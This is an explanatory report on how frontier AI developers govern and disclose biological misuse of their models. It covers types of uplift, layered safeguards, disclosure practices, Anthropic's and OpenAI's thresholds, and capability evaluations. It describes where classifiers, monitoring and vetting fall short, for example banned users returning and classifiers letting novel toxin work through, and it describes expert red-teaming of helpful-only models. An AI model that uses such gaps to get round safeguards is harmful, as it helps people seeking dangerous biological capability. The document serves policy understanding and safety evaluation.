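# How Frontier AI Developers Govern and Disclose Biological Misuse of Their Models

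## What is biological misuse of AI, and what can a developer do about it?

Biological misuse of AI means using an AI model in ways that could help someone make, enhance or release a harmful biological agent or toxin. The main concern is general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT models (which power ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. These systems answer questions, write code, analyse data and can now carry out long tasks with little supervision. The three companies are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Other firms and universities build specialised models that predict or design proteins and genomes. General-purpose models can increasingly operate these tools for users who could not do so alone.

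Every safety policy that a frontier developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The company gave two reasons for singling out biology. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and ordinary laboratory equipment have weakened the material obstacles that used to act as a passive defence. It added that a model, unlike a website, can help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. It still classed biological risk as low-probability and high-impact.

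### Three kinds of uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the resources they already have, which in most studies means the internet. It depends on the person and the task as much as on the model. People often use the word for three separate fears without distinguishing them.

The most familiar concern is that a novice could use AI to reproduce a known weapon. Much of the relevant science is public, but a beginner has trouble finding it, telling good information from bad, and above all doing the lab work. That work depends on what biologists call tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. The main dispute is over how far a model can substitute for it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the trials and reports different results for computer-based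 and laboratory tasks. In one study, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though they got somewhat further. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the studies measured different things. The laboratory trial is also weak evidence about the stronger models on sale now.

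A trained biologist who wants to work faster does not need the field explained. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while scientists from a neighbouring discipline can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. A state weapons programme already has staff and equipment, so its relative gain may be small, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when the programme can act on it at once. This kind of uplift is also easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary scientific productivity from outside.

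Another concern is that an expert could use AI to make an agent that does not occur in nature, or a more harmful version of one that does. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have often screened orders by comparing them with known hazardous sequences, and a new enough design might not resemble any of them. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen from end to end and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. In the nearest result, researchers used AI models to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and obtained 16 viable phages. This is real progress, but a working sequence is still far from an agent that spreads between people and makes them ill.

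The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or lets unskilled ones in. The answer affects the design of safeguards, because a filter that blocks instructions for known weapons hinders a novice but may do little to stop an expert working on something else. Anthropic concentrated its tests on non-experts in 2025. A year later, the company said in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that it could no longer give the assurance it had given about older models, that they fell well short of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

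### Why intent is hard to read

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both medicine and weapons. Vaccine research is the standard example. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A request for help growing a virus can therefore look the same whether it comes from a vaccine team or from somebody planning an attack. Drugs raise the same difficulty. Scientists developed the blood-pressure medicine captopril after isolating components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A developer can therefore learn little about a person from the subject of their question.

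A user's stated purpose does not reliably show whether the work is harmful either. A capable attacker will describe the work as ordinary research, and Anthropic treats open talk of causing harm as a sign that the user is probably not very sophisticated. Users can also answer honestly and be wrong about what their work is for. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's purpose.

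The remaining evidence is context: the institution behind the work, the order of the tasks, the source of funding, and any effort to hide an identity. Each of these can also have an innocent explanation. Anthropic's five biological cases of September 2026 rested largely on such evidence, and the company did not claim that the scientists involved intended harm.

### Where a developer can act

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. Developers use several at once. This is consistent with a warning from the research organisation RAND, reported in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, that no single safeguard can stop an actor from trying to develop weapons with AI. Each safeguard gives the developer different information.

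**Training the model to refuse.** During training, a developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. Plainly harmful questions are easier to handle than those on dual-use topics such as virology or genetic engineering. For dual-use topics, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes giving the general public high-level explanations that an expert would find useful, while withholding the step-by-step detail and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need. This safeguard relies only on information in the conversation, so the model usually cannot check whether a user who claims to work at a hospital does so.

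**Classifiers.** A classifier is a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's staff write rules for what to block and what to allow, which they call a constitution, then produce training examples from those rules and train the classifier on them. The company deliberately sets the boundary so that the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin that makes it less likely that a dangerous one gets through. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions from that model to a weaker one. In August it redrew the boundary, which cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing.

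A classifier is the fastest of the layers because it can stop an answer before the user receives it. But it sorts content, so it can't distinguish a legitimate researcher from a malicious user when both send the same dual-use request. It also covers only what its designers chose to cover. Anthropic designed its biology classifier to keep novices away from known, potentially catastrophic weapons, so in two of the September cases it largely let through work on novel toxins and venoms, as intended.

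**Account monitoring and bans.** Monitoring lets a developer examine weeks of an account's activity, rather than a single exchange, and look for signs of who runs it. OpenAI reviews suspicious biological exchanges automatically and, where necessary, has a person review them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its team of investigators examines what a user was doing, tries to establish who the user was, and bans the accounts. Of all the layers, this one comes closest to revealing intent, but it is slow, and the user may have had the answers for some time before an investigator works out what happened. A banned user can also return, as one operator did within days of being banned by Anthropic in May 2026.

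Monitoring also needs records, which many business customers do not want a developer to keep. Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer's systems analyse prompts and responses and then discard them, as Help Net Security explains in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Automated checks can still run, but investigators have no history to review. Anthropic's planned compromise stores the data in the customer's own cloud and sends any alerts to the customer, whose staff do the human review by default. This protects business secrets, but it makes the safeguard depend partly on the customer's diligence, and it would work poorly if the customer were the one misusing the model.

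**Trusted access.** A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. The developer assesses the person and institution before the question, which reverses the usual order. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic limits Mythos to organisations it has vetted and has a verification programme for life scientists. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, only through trusted access, and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September 2026. For another programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among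 other things.

Vetting gives a developer facts that no classifier can extract from a prompt. But it cannot show what happens in the laboratory afterwards, and it offers little protection against insiders. Chan and colleagues count insiders as a distinct risk because insiders already hold the authorisation that vetting checks for. A researcher in a programme like Biopreparat might also pass, having a respectable employer and an honest belief in the work.

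**Protecting the weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. A thief could use it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account bans, and could try to train away its refusals. OpenAI limits who can reach the weights, restricts what data can leave its systems, and runs a programme against insider threats. These controls can reveal an attempt to copy the model, but not what paying customers do with it. They do not apply to open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

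### Four kinds of disclosure

Outsiders learn about most of this only when a company discloses it, either by choice or because the law requires it. Companies disclose it in four forms, which have different readers and leave out different information.

A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it promises to do when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Legislators and policy researchers read these documents to see what a company has committed to, and the company's staff have to apply them. A framework describes a plan, so it doesn't show whether a given model passed its tests or whether the company kept its word.

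Developers publish test results in the **system card** that accompanies a new model, or in a **risk report**, a periodic document that assesses the risk from all of a developer's models together. The natural readers are independent researchers, safety institutes, journalists and large customers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, automated tests, and an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI specialists. These documents tend to give the least detail on biology. Bengio and colleagues found that developers report results in varying detail or withhold them entirely because they are sensitive, and OpenAI says it holds back details that could help people get around its safeguards. There is good reason to withhold such information, but readers then can't check the developer's conclusion. A system card also can't cover how the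 public uses a model after release, because it is published at the same time as the model.

The **threat report** describes misuse that a company has found on its own service, for an audience of security teams, rival developers, officials and the press. The company chooses which cases to include. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a report on accounts linked to China, calls its selection "a limited snapshot", and Anthropic said in a statement quoted by the Associated Press that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse". Readers can't tell from such a selection how common misuse is, and cases that the company failed to detect are missing. Anthropic also withheld the countries, institutions and specific agents in its biology cases, partly to avoid exposing working scientists to harm.

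A **private report to an authority** can include those details. It goes to a few police officers, intelligence analysts or other officials who may be able to do something about a named person. The public does not see it and generally cannot tell whether it exists. OpenAI said in 2025 that it "may notify relevant law enforcement" in egregious cases, which leaves the decision with the company. Anthropic says it passed its findings in one of the September cases to government authorities and other affected AI companies. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer, and that OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, which the law did not require it to do.

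### What developers see and governments do not

These choices matter more as scientists bring more of their work to AI models. A researcher who uses a model every day may show it grant applications, experimental plans, raw data and drafts of progress reports, often long before any of it is published. Anthropic argues that AI providers are beginning to see threats that even governments and intergovernmental bodies cannot, and that early warnings from providers could support policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. The basic claim is plausible, given what users type into these systems, although the company has an interest in making its records sound valuable and outsiders cannot inspect them.

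Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that governments have distinct knowledge of what threat actors plan and intend. An account that looks like routine virology to a company's reviewer might be significant to an agency that already has a file on the laboratory, but in most cases the company's staff decide whether to tell the agency.

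## What do the companies' safety frameworks commit them to?

A safety framework is the main set of rules that a frontier developer writes for itself on how to protect its models and what to publish about them. Most companies wrote theirs because of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where developers promised to publish one by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists twelve companies that had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They faced no penalty under the commitments, which were voluntary. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework.

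Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). Both set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

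Stelling and colleagues, who took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, also expect a company to promise that if it can't get its safeguards working, it will pause development or release until it can. They cite the Seoul commitments in support. Anthropic made this promise earlier than most but withdrew it in 2026.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. They are commonly called CB-1 and CB-2, although neither label appears in the policy.

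Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model crosses it when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic does not quantify "significantly" or "catastrophic".

A model crosses the CB-2 threshold, which covers new weapons, when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development. The resulting weapon must also be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic explains the test with an imagined team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. With only the best AI models of 2023, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to get from designing an agent to releasing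 it. A newer model that could replace that specialist for the whole project would cross the threshold.

Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. Three months earlier, in its *Risk Report* (2026), the company had described the threat as a weapon that could cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and had asked whether a model could give uplift to well-resourced actors. The new wording lowers the level of harm but requires more capability. The model must now be able to replace a top specialist from start to finish, so one that solved a single hard stage of the work might not meet the threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern".

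For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

At CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers, vetting for users who want exemptions from the classifiers, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also expects to meet the industry recommendation, under which a developer must make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

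At CB-2, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them early. The industry recommendation is much harder to meet at this threshold, because even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to defeat the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic does not repeat that it expects to meet the recommendation, so it promises less relative to its own view of what safety requires, even though the danger is greater.

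Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing its models against both thresholds and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether development and release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic may redact the public version for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists and give at least 200 employees the full text. In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel ones as low "with substantial uncertainty".

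### OpenAI's High and Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, also sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tests its models mainly for biological ability and uses the results as the indicator for chemical weapons too, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

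OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI compares the model's assistance with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The 2021 date keeps the threshold fixed. If OpenAI compared each model with whatever was on the market, the threshold would rise every time a competitor released something stronger, and no model might ever cross it. Anthropic likewise fixes its CB-2 threshold by using 2023 models as the comparison.

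A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. It is also Critical if, when connected to laboratory tools, it can engineer or synthesize a regulated or new threat without human intervention.

At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate security while developing the model and robust safeguards against misuse before releasing it. At Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the firmest commitment on biology in either company's framework, but OpenAI still writes the standard and decides when it has met it.

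The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. For major releases, the company promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI must also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety.

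OpenAI has applied the Critical level once, for cybersecurity rather than biology. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* designated OpenAI's Astra model Critical in cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for its release. The sentence about halting development is the same for both categories, so the episode suggests that a Critical rating in biology would delay a model but not necessarily keep it off the market.

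In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was still using the old levels on 30 October, when it rated its new model for biologists High (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo*, 2026). The people applying the framework may have changed too. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article in the Russian technology press, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and divided the team's work on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks among other units.

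| Threshold | Operative wording | What crossing it triggers | Who decides | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use known weapons | ASL-3 protections, maintained or improved | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A risk report every three to six months, with each redaction disclosed |
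| Anthropic, CB-2 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses, plus advice to policymakers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A risk report every three to six months, with each redaction disclosed |
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known threats | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Tests, reasons for release and, above High, safeguards; redactions allowed |
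| OpenAI, Critical | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or produce a threat without human intervention | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Tests, reasons for release and safeguards; redactions allowed |

Both companies set the lower threshold at helping novices make known weapons and the higher one at helping skilled people make new weapons. An expert who uses a model to produce a known agent more quickly doesn't fit either description well. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold closer to this case, for models that could substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes, but that wording is absent from version 3.4. Safeguards built to stop novices will also stop some experts, but a company could still accurately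 report that a model was below its higher threshold while the model was helping a state laboratory work more quickly.

The publication duties in the companies' frameworks cover what a model can do and how the company protects it. Neither company's publication duties include disclosing individual cases of misuse or reporting dangerous users to the authorities. This gap bears on the events of 2026, because the duties covered neither Anthropic's publication of its five biological cases nor OpenAI's decision to ban users without reporting them.

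### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Amazon

Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies to address all four dangers that Stelling and colleagues looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. But its framework relies heavily on optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which gives outsiders little to hold the company to.

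Meta's framework best explains how a model might lead to a catastrophe. For each outcome Meta wants to prevent, it describes a threat scenario, the abilities a model would need, and the steps from those abilities to the outcome. A reader can then ask which safeguard would interrupt the scenario. Meta also makes more detailed promises than Google DeepMind about monitoring models after release. Amazon acknowledges that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, might reveal new kinds of risk, but neither Amazon nor any other company describes a process for looking for them.

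xAI is the clearest example of a promise that changed when it became inconvenient. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. The order of events does not prove why xAI removed them. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results.

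### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training and deploying models if its safeguards were not ready. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces the promise to the policy's first version, in which Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

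Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with the current division between company plans and industry recommendations. Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to the public depends on what every developer does, so a pause by one careful company might achieve little. Anthropic thinks a pause could even do harm, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also argues that it can't say far ahead which tests or protections a future model will need. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid and now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, whatever form the argument takes.

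Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the day of the change that the old pledge was never as firm as it sounded. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He still expected some people to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments".

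Anthropic also monitored its own compliance with the pledge. In a review of the policy's first year, it disclosed several lapses, which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, and its explanation for the extension is reasonable, but it changed its own deadline after missing it.

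The argument against version 3.0 is that if every developer treats its rivals' conduct as a reason to continue, none has a reason to stop first. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed version 2.2, had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. They also argue that a stated limit on acceptable risk is useful even to outsiders with no power over the company, because it makes any later weakening visible. Under the old pledge, anyone could ask whether Anthropic had released a model without adequate protections, but the new text allows the company to release such a model, publish its reasoning and remain in compliance.

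Anthropic makes a better case for the change itself than for making it now. The company acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals go ahead, "has not yet arisen". If Karnofsky is right about the earlier versions, they already gave the company a way out if that happened. The better defence of the change is that a company should not say it would pause if it would not.

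In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all the relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the automation of AI research, so a model could cross CB-2, the threshold for novel biological weapons, without triggering either. Such a model would be covered only by a general statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

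### What a company may do when a rival is less careful

OpenAI kept its requirements but wrote an exception into them. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

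These conditions are stricter than they first appear in one respect, because OpenAI could not relax its safeguards without disclosing it. The condition about overall risk is easier to satisfy. Once a dangerous model is freely available, adding another may seem to make little difference, especially if the rival's safeguards are weak. The duty to stay more protective than the rival would then require OpenAI to be only slightly more careful than the least careful company in the market. If several developers had the same clause, each relaxation could justify the next.

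The reasoning behind the exception has some force in biology. An attacker needs only one model that will help, so strict refusals at OpenAI do little good if an equally able model elsewhere answers the question. Strict refusals also hinder legitimate scientists somewhat. Still, a second weakly protected model gives an attacker another chance, because models differ in ability and ease of use and the attacker may not know which one is the most permissive.

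Anthropic no longer promises to meet a fixed standard regardless of what its rivals do, so its policy has no equivalent clause for lowering one. The policy instead sets conditions on "marginal risk analysis", Anthropic's term for arguing that its own systems add relatively little to a danger that other systems already create. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies on such an analysis to go ahead, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, how that affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, not just the chief executive.

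OpenAI sets conditions on the resulting safeguards, while Anthropic sets conditions on how it reaches and explains its decision. Outsiders can check more under OpenAI's approach, provided they can compare two companies' safeguards. Either company can act without first persuading anyone outside it.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies on risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could cause harm. Risk analysis covers the thresholds and the level of risk the company will accept. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks them.

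Two people scored the criteria from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. Wording such as "we may consider" received less credit than "we will".

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
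| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row gives the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not making commitments that a competitor has already made. The gap is widest in governance, where a company can borrow methods from banks or airlines without waiting for new research.

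Risk tolerance is one of the frameworks' weakest areas, and it matters a great deal for biology. A risk tolerance is the maximum risk that a company will accept, for example a number of deaths combined with a probability. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining one. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a number of casualties but no acceptable probability. Without that probability, the company's leaders can decide what a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" means when they have a model ready to release. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar complaint about version 2. It described the framework as better organised than its predecessor, but found that OpenAI had not stated how confident it must be in its safeguards, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

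Independent checks inside the companies were also scarce. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero as well, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail.

The researchers measured companies against mature industries with decades of experience of accidents, and they call their benchmark aspirational, so a score of 34% is not a failing grade. They assessed only the written frameworks, and the scores therefore do not reflect unwritten practices or whether companies keep their promises. They also checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was adequate. A company could earn credit for a clear threshold that it had set far too high. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

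Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of company behaviour, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that received the top score in the table. Version 3.0 removed a firm promise, which would lower its score under the same method, but added regular risk reports and rules for outside review, which might raise it.

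Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account. That seems right for biology, where the key terms are open to judgement and the company's own staff do the judging. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The companies have responded partly by writing separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties in California and the European Union, and Anthropic likewise deals with legal requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce a promise made in the better-known voluntary policy.

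### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it and called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

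Those three terms concern how a company supervises itself. They are not specific to biology, and they do not set a level of danger at which a company must act. A signatory could rewrite its biological threshold without obviously breaking any of them.

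## How does a company decide that a model is dangerous in biology?

Frontier developers estimate whether a model would "significantly help" someone make a biological weapon by testing it on harmless or partial substitutes for the task, because measuring this directly would mean letting people try to make one. They start with question sets that a computer can score, then ask specialists to probe the model, and sometimes run trials in which volunteers attempt a task with and without it. Senior staff then decide what the results mean taken together.

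### From test scores to a decision

Developers do much of this testing on a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to answer everything. The ordinary version would refuse many of the questions, so its low score would show little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the helpful-only version still tended to hold back on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use tasks, though the company thought this too minor to change its conclusions.

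Knowledge tests are the cheapest step. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Experts averaged 22.1% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. By February 2026 every model Anthropic was comparing had beaten the experts. The test can therefore no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, and the company now uses it to follow the trend in scores.

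Experts still outscore models on some other tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a test of 108 questions, each asking how to fix a serious error planted in a published laboratory procedure. The median score among 19 scientists with PhDs was 42%, and none of the models reached it. OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43% for its o3 model, just above that median, but o3 fell below it after the company did more to exclude answers the model could have looked up.

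In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model and then rate what they received. They can find strengths and weaknesses that a fixed set of questions misses. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that can browse the web and run code. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, but they also found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. These findings are informed opinions from a few people, and they don't show whether someone would do better with the model than with a search engine.

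To measure how much a model helps beyond what people can do with the internet alone, a company needs a control group. In Anthropic's planning trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Laboratory trials test the real concern more directly but are much harder to run. Anthropic ran a small one in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures, and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the company took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. However, the trial was too small and its tasks too easy to support much of a conclusion either way.

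Anthropic's specialists write up their findings and collect comments from colleagues before the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The company sets benchmarks for several tests but gives no formula for combining them, so the overall decision is a matter of judgement.

### Why companies restrict models they have not shown to be dangerous

A company might apply strong safeguards because its tests show that a model gives people a large uplift, or because its tests can't rule that out. The safeguards can be identical, but in the second case the company has found only that it can no longer show the model to be safe, not that the model is dangerous.

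Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is the clearest example. In the planning trial, people with only the internet scored 25% on average and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, which is 2.53 times as much. This was below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set for its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. Anthropic still applied ASL-3 because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training.

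That was a sensible reading of the evidence. Anthropic reported the 63% with a margin of 13 points either way, and the top of that range, about three times the control group's score, exceeds the threshold. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, who tested the model for three days, also found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, although the remaining errors would have stopped many attackers. The precautionary approach does not put every model under stricter protections. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times the control group's score, and Anthropic left it under its ordinary protections.

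Most decisions since then have rested on the same kind of reasoning, partly because the tests have gaps. Anthropic lists three: it doesn't know how skilled a real attacker would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and the tests measure related skills rather than a whole months-long project. OpenAI says its results are a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that its testers missed. Releasing a dangerous model could also contribute to a catastrophe, which is a worse error than inconveniencing scientists by restricting a harmless one.

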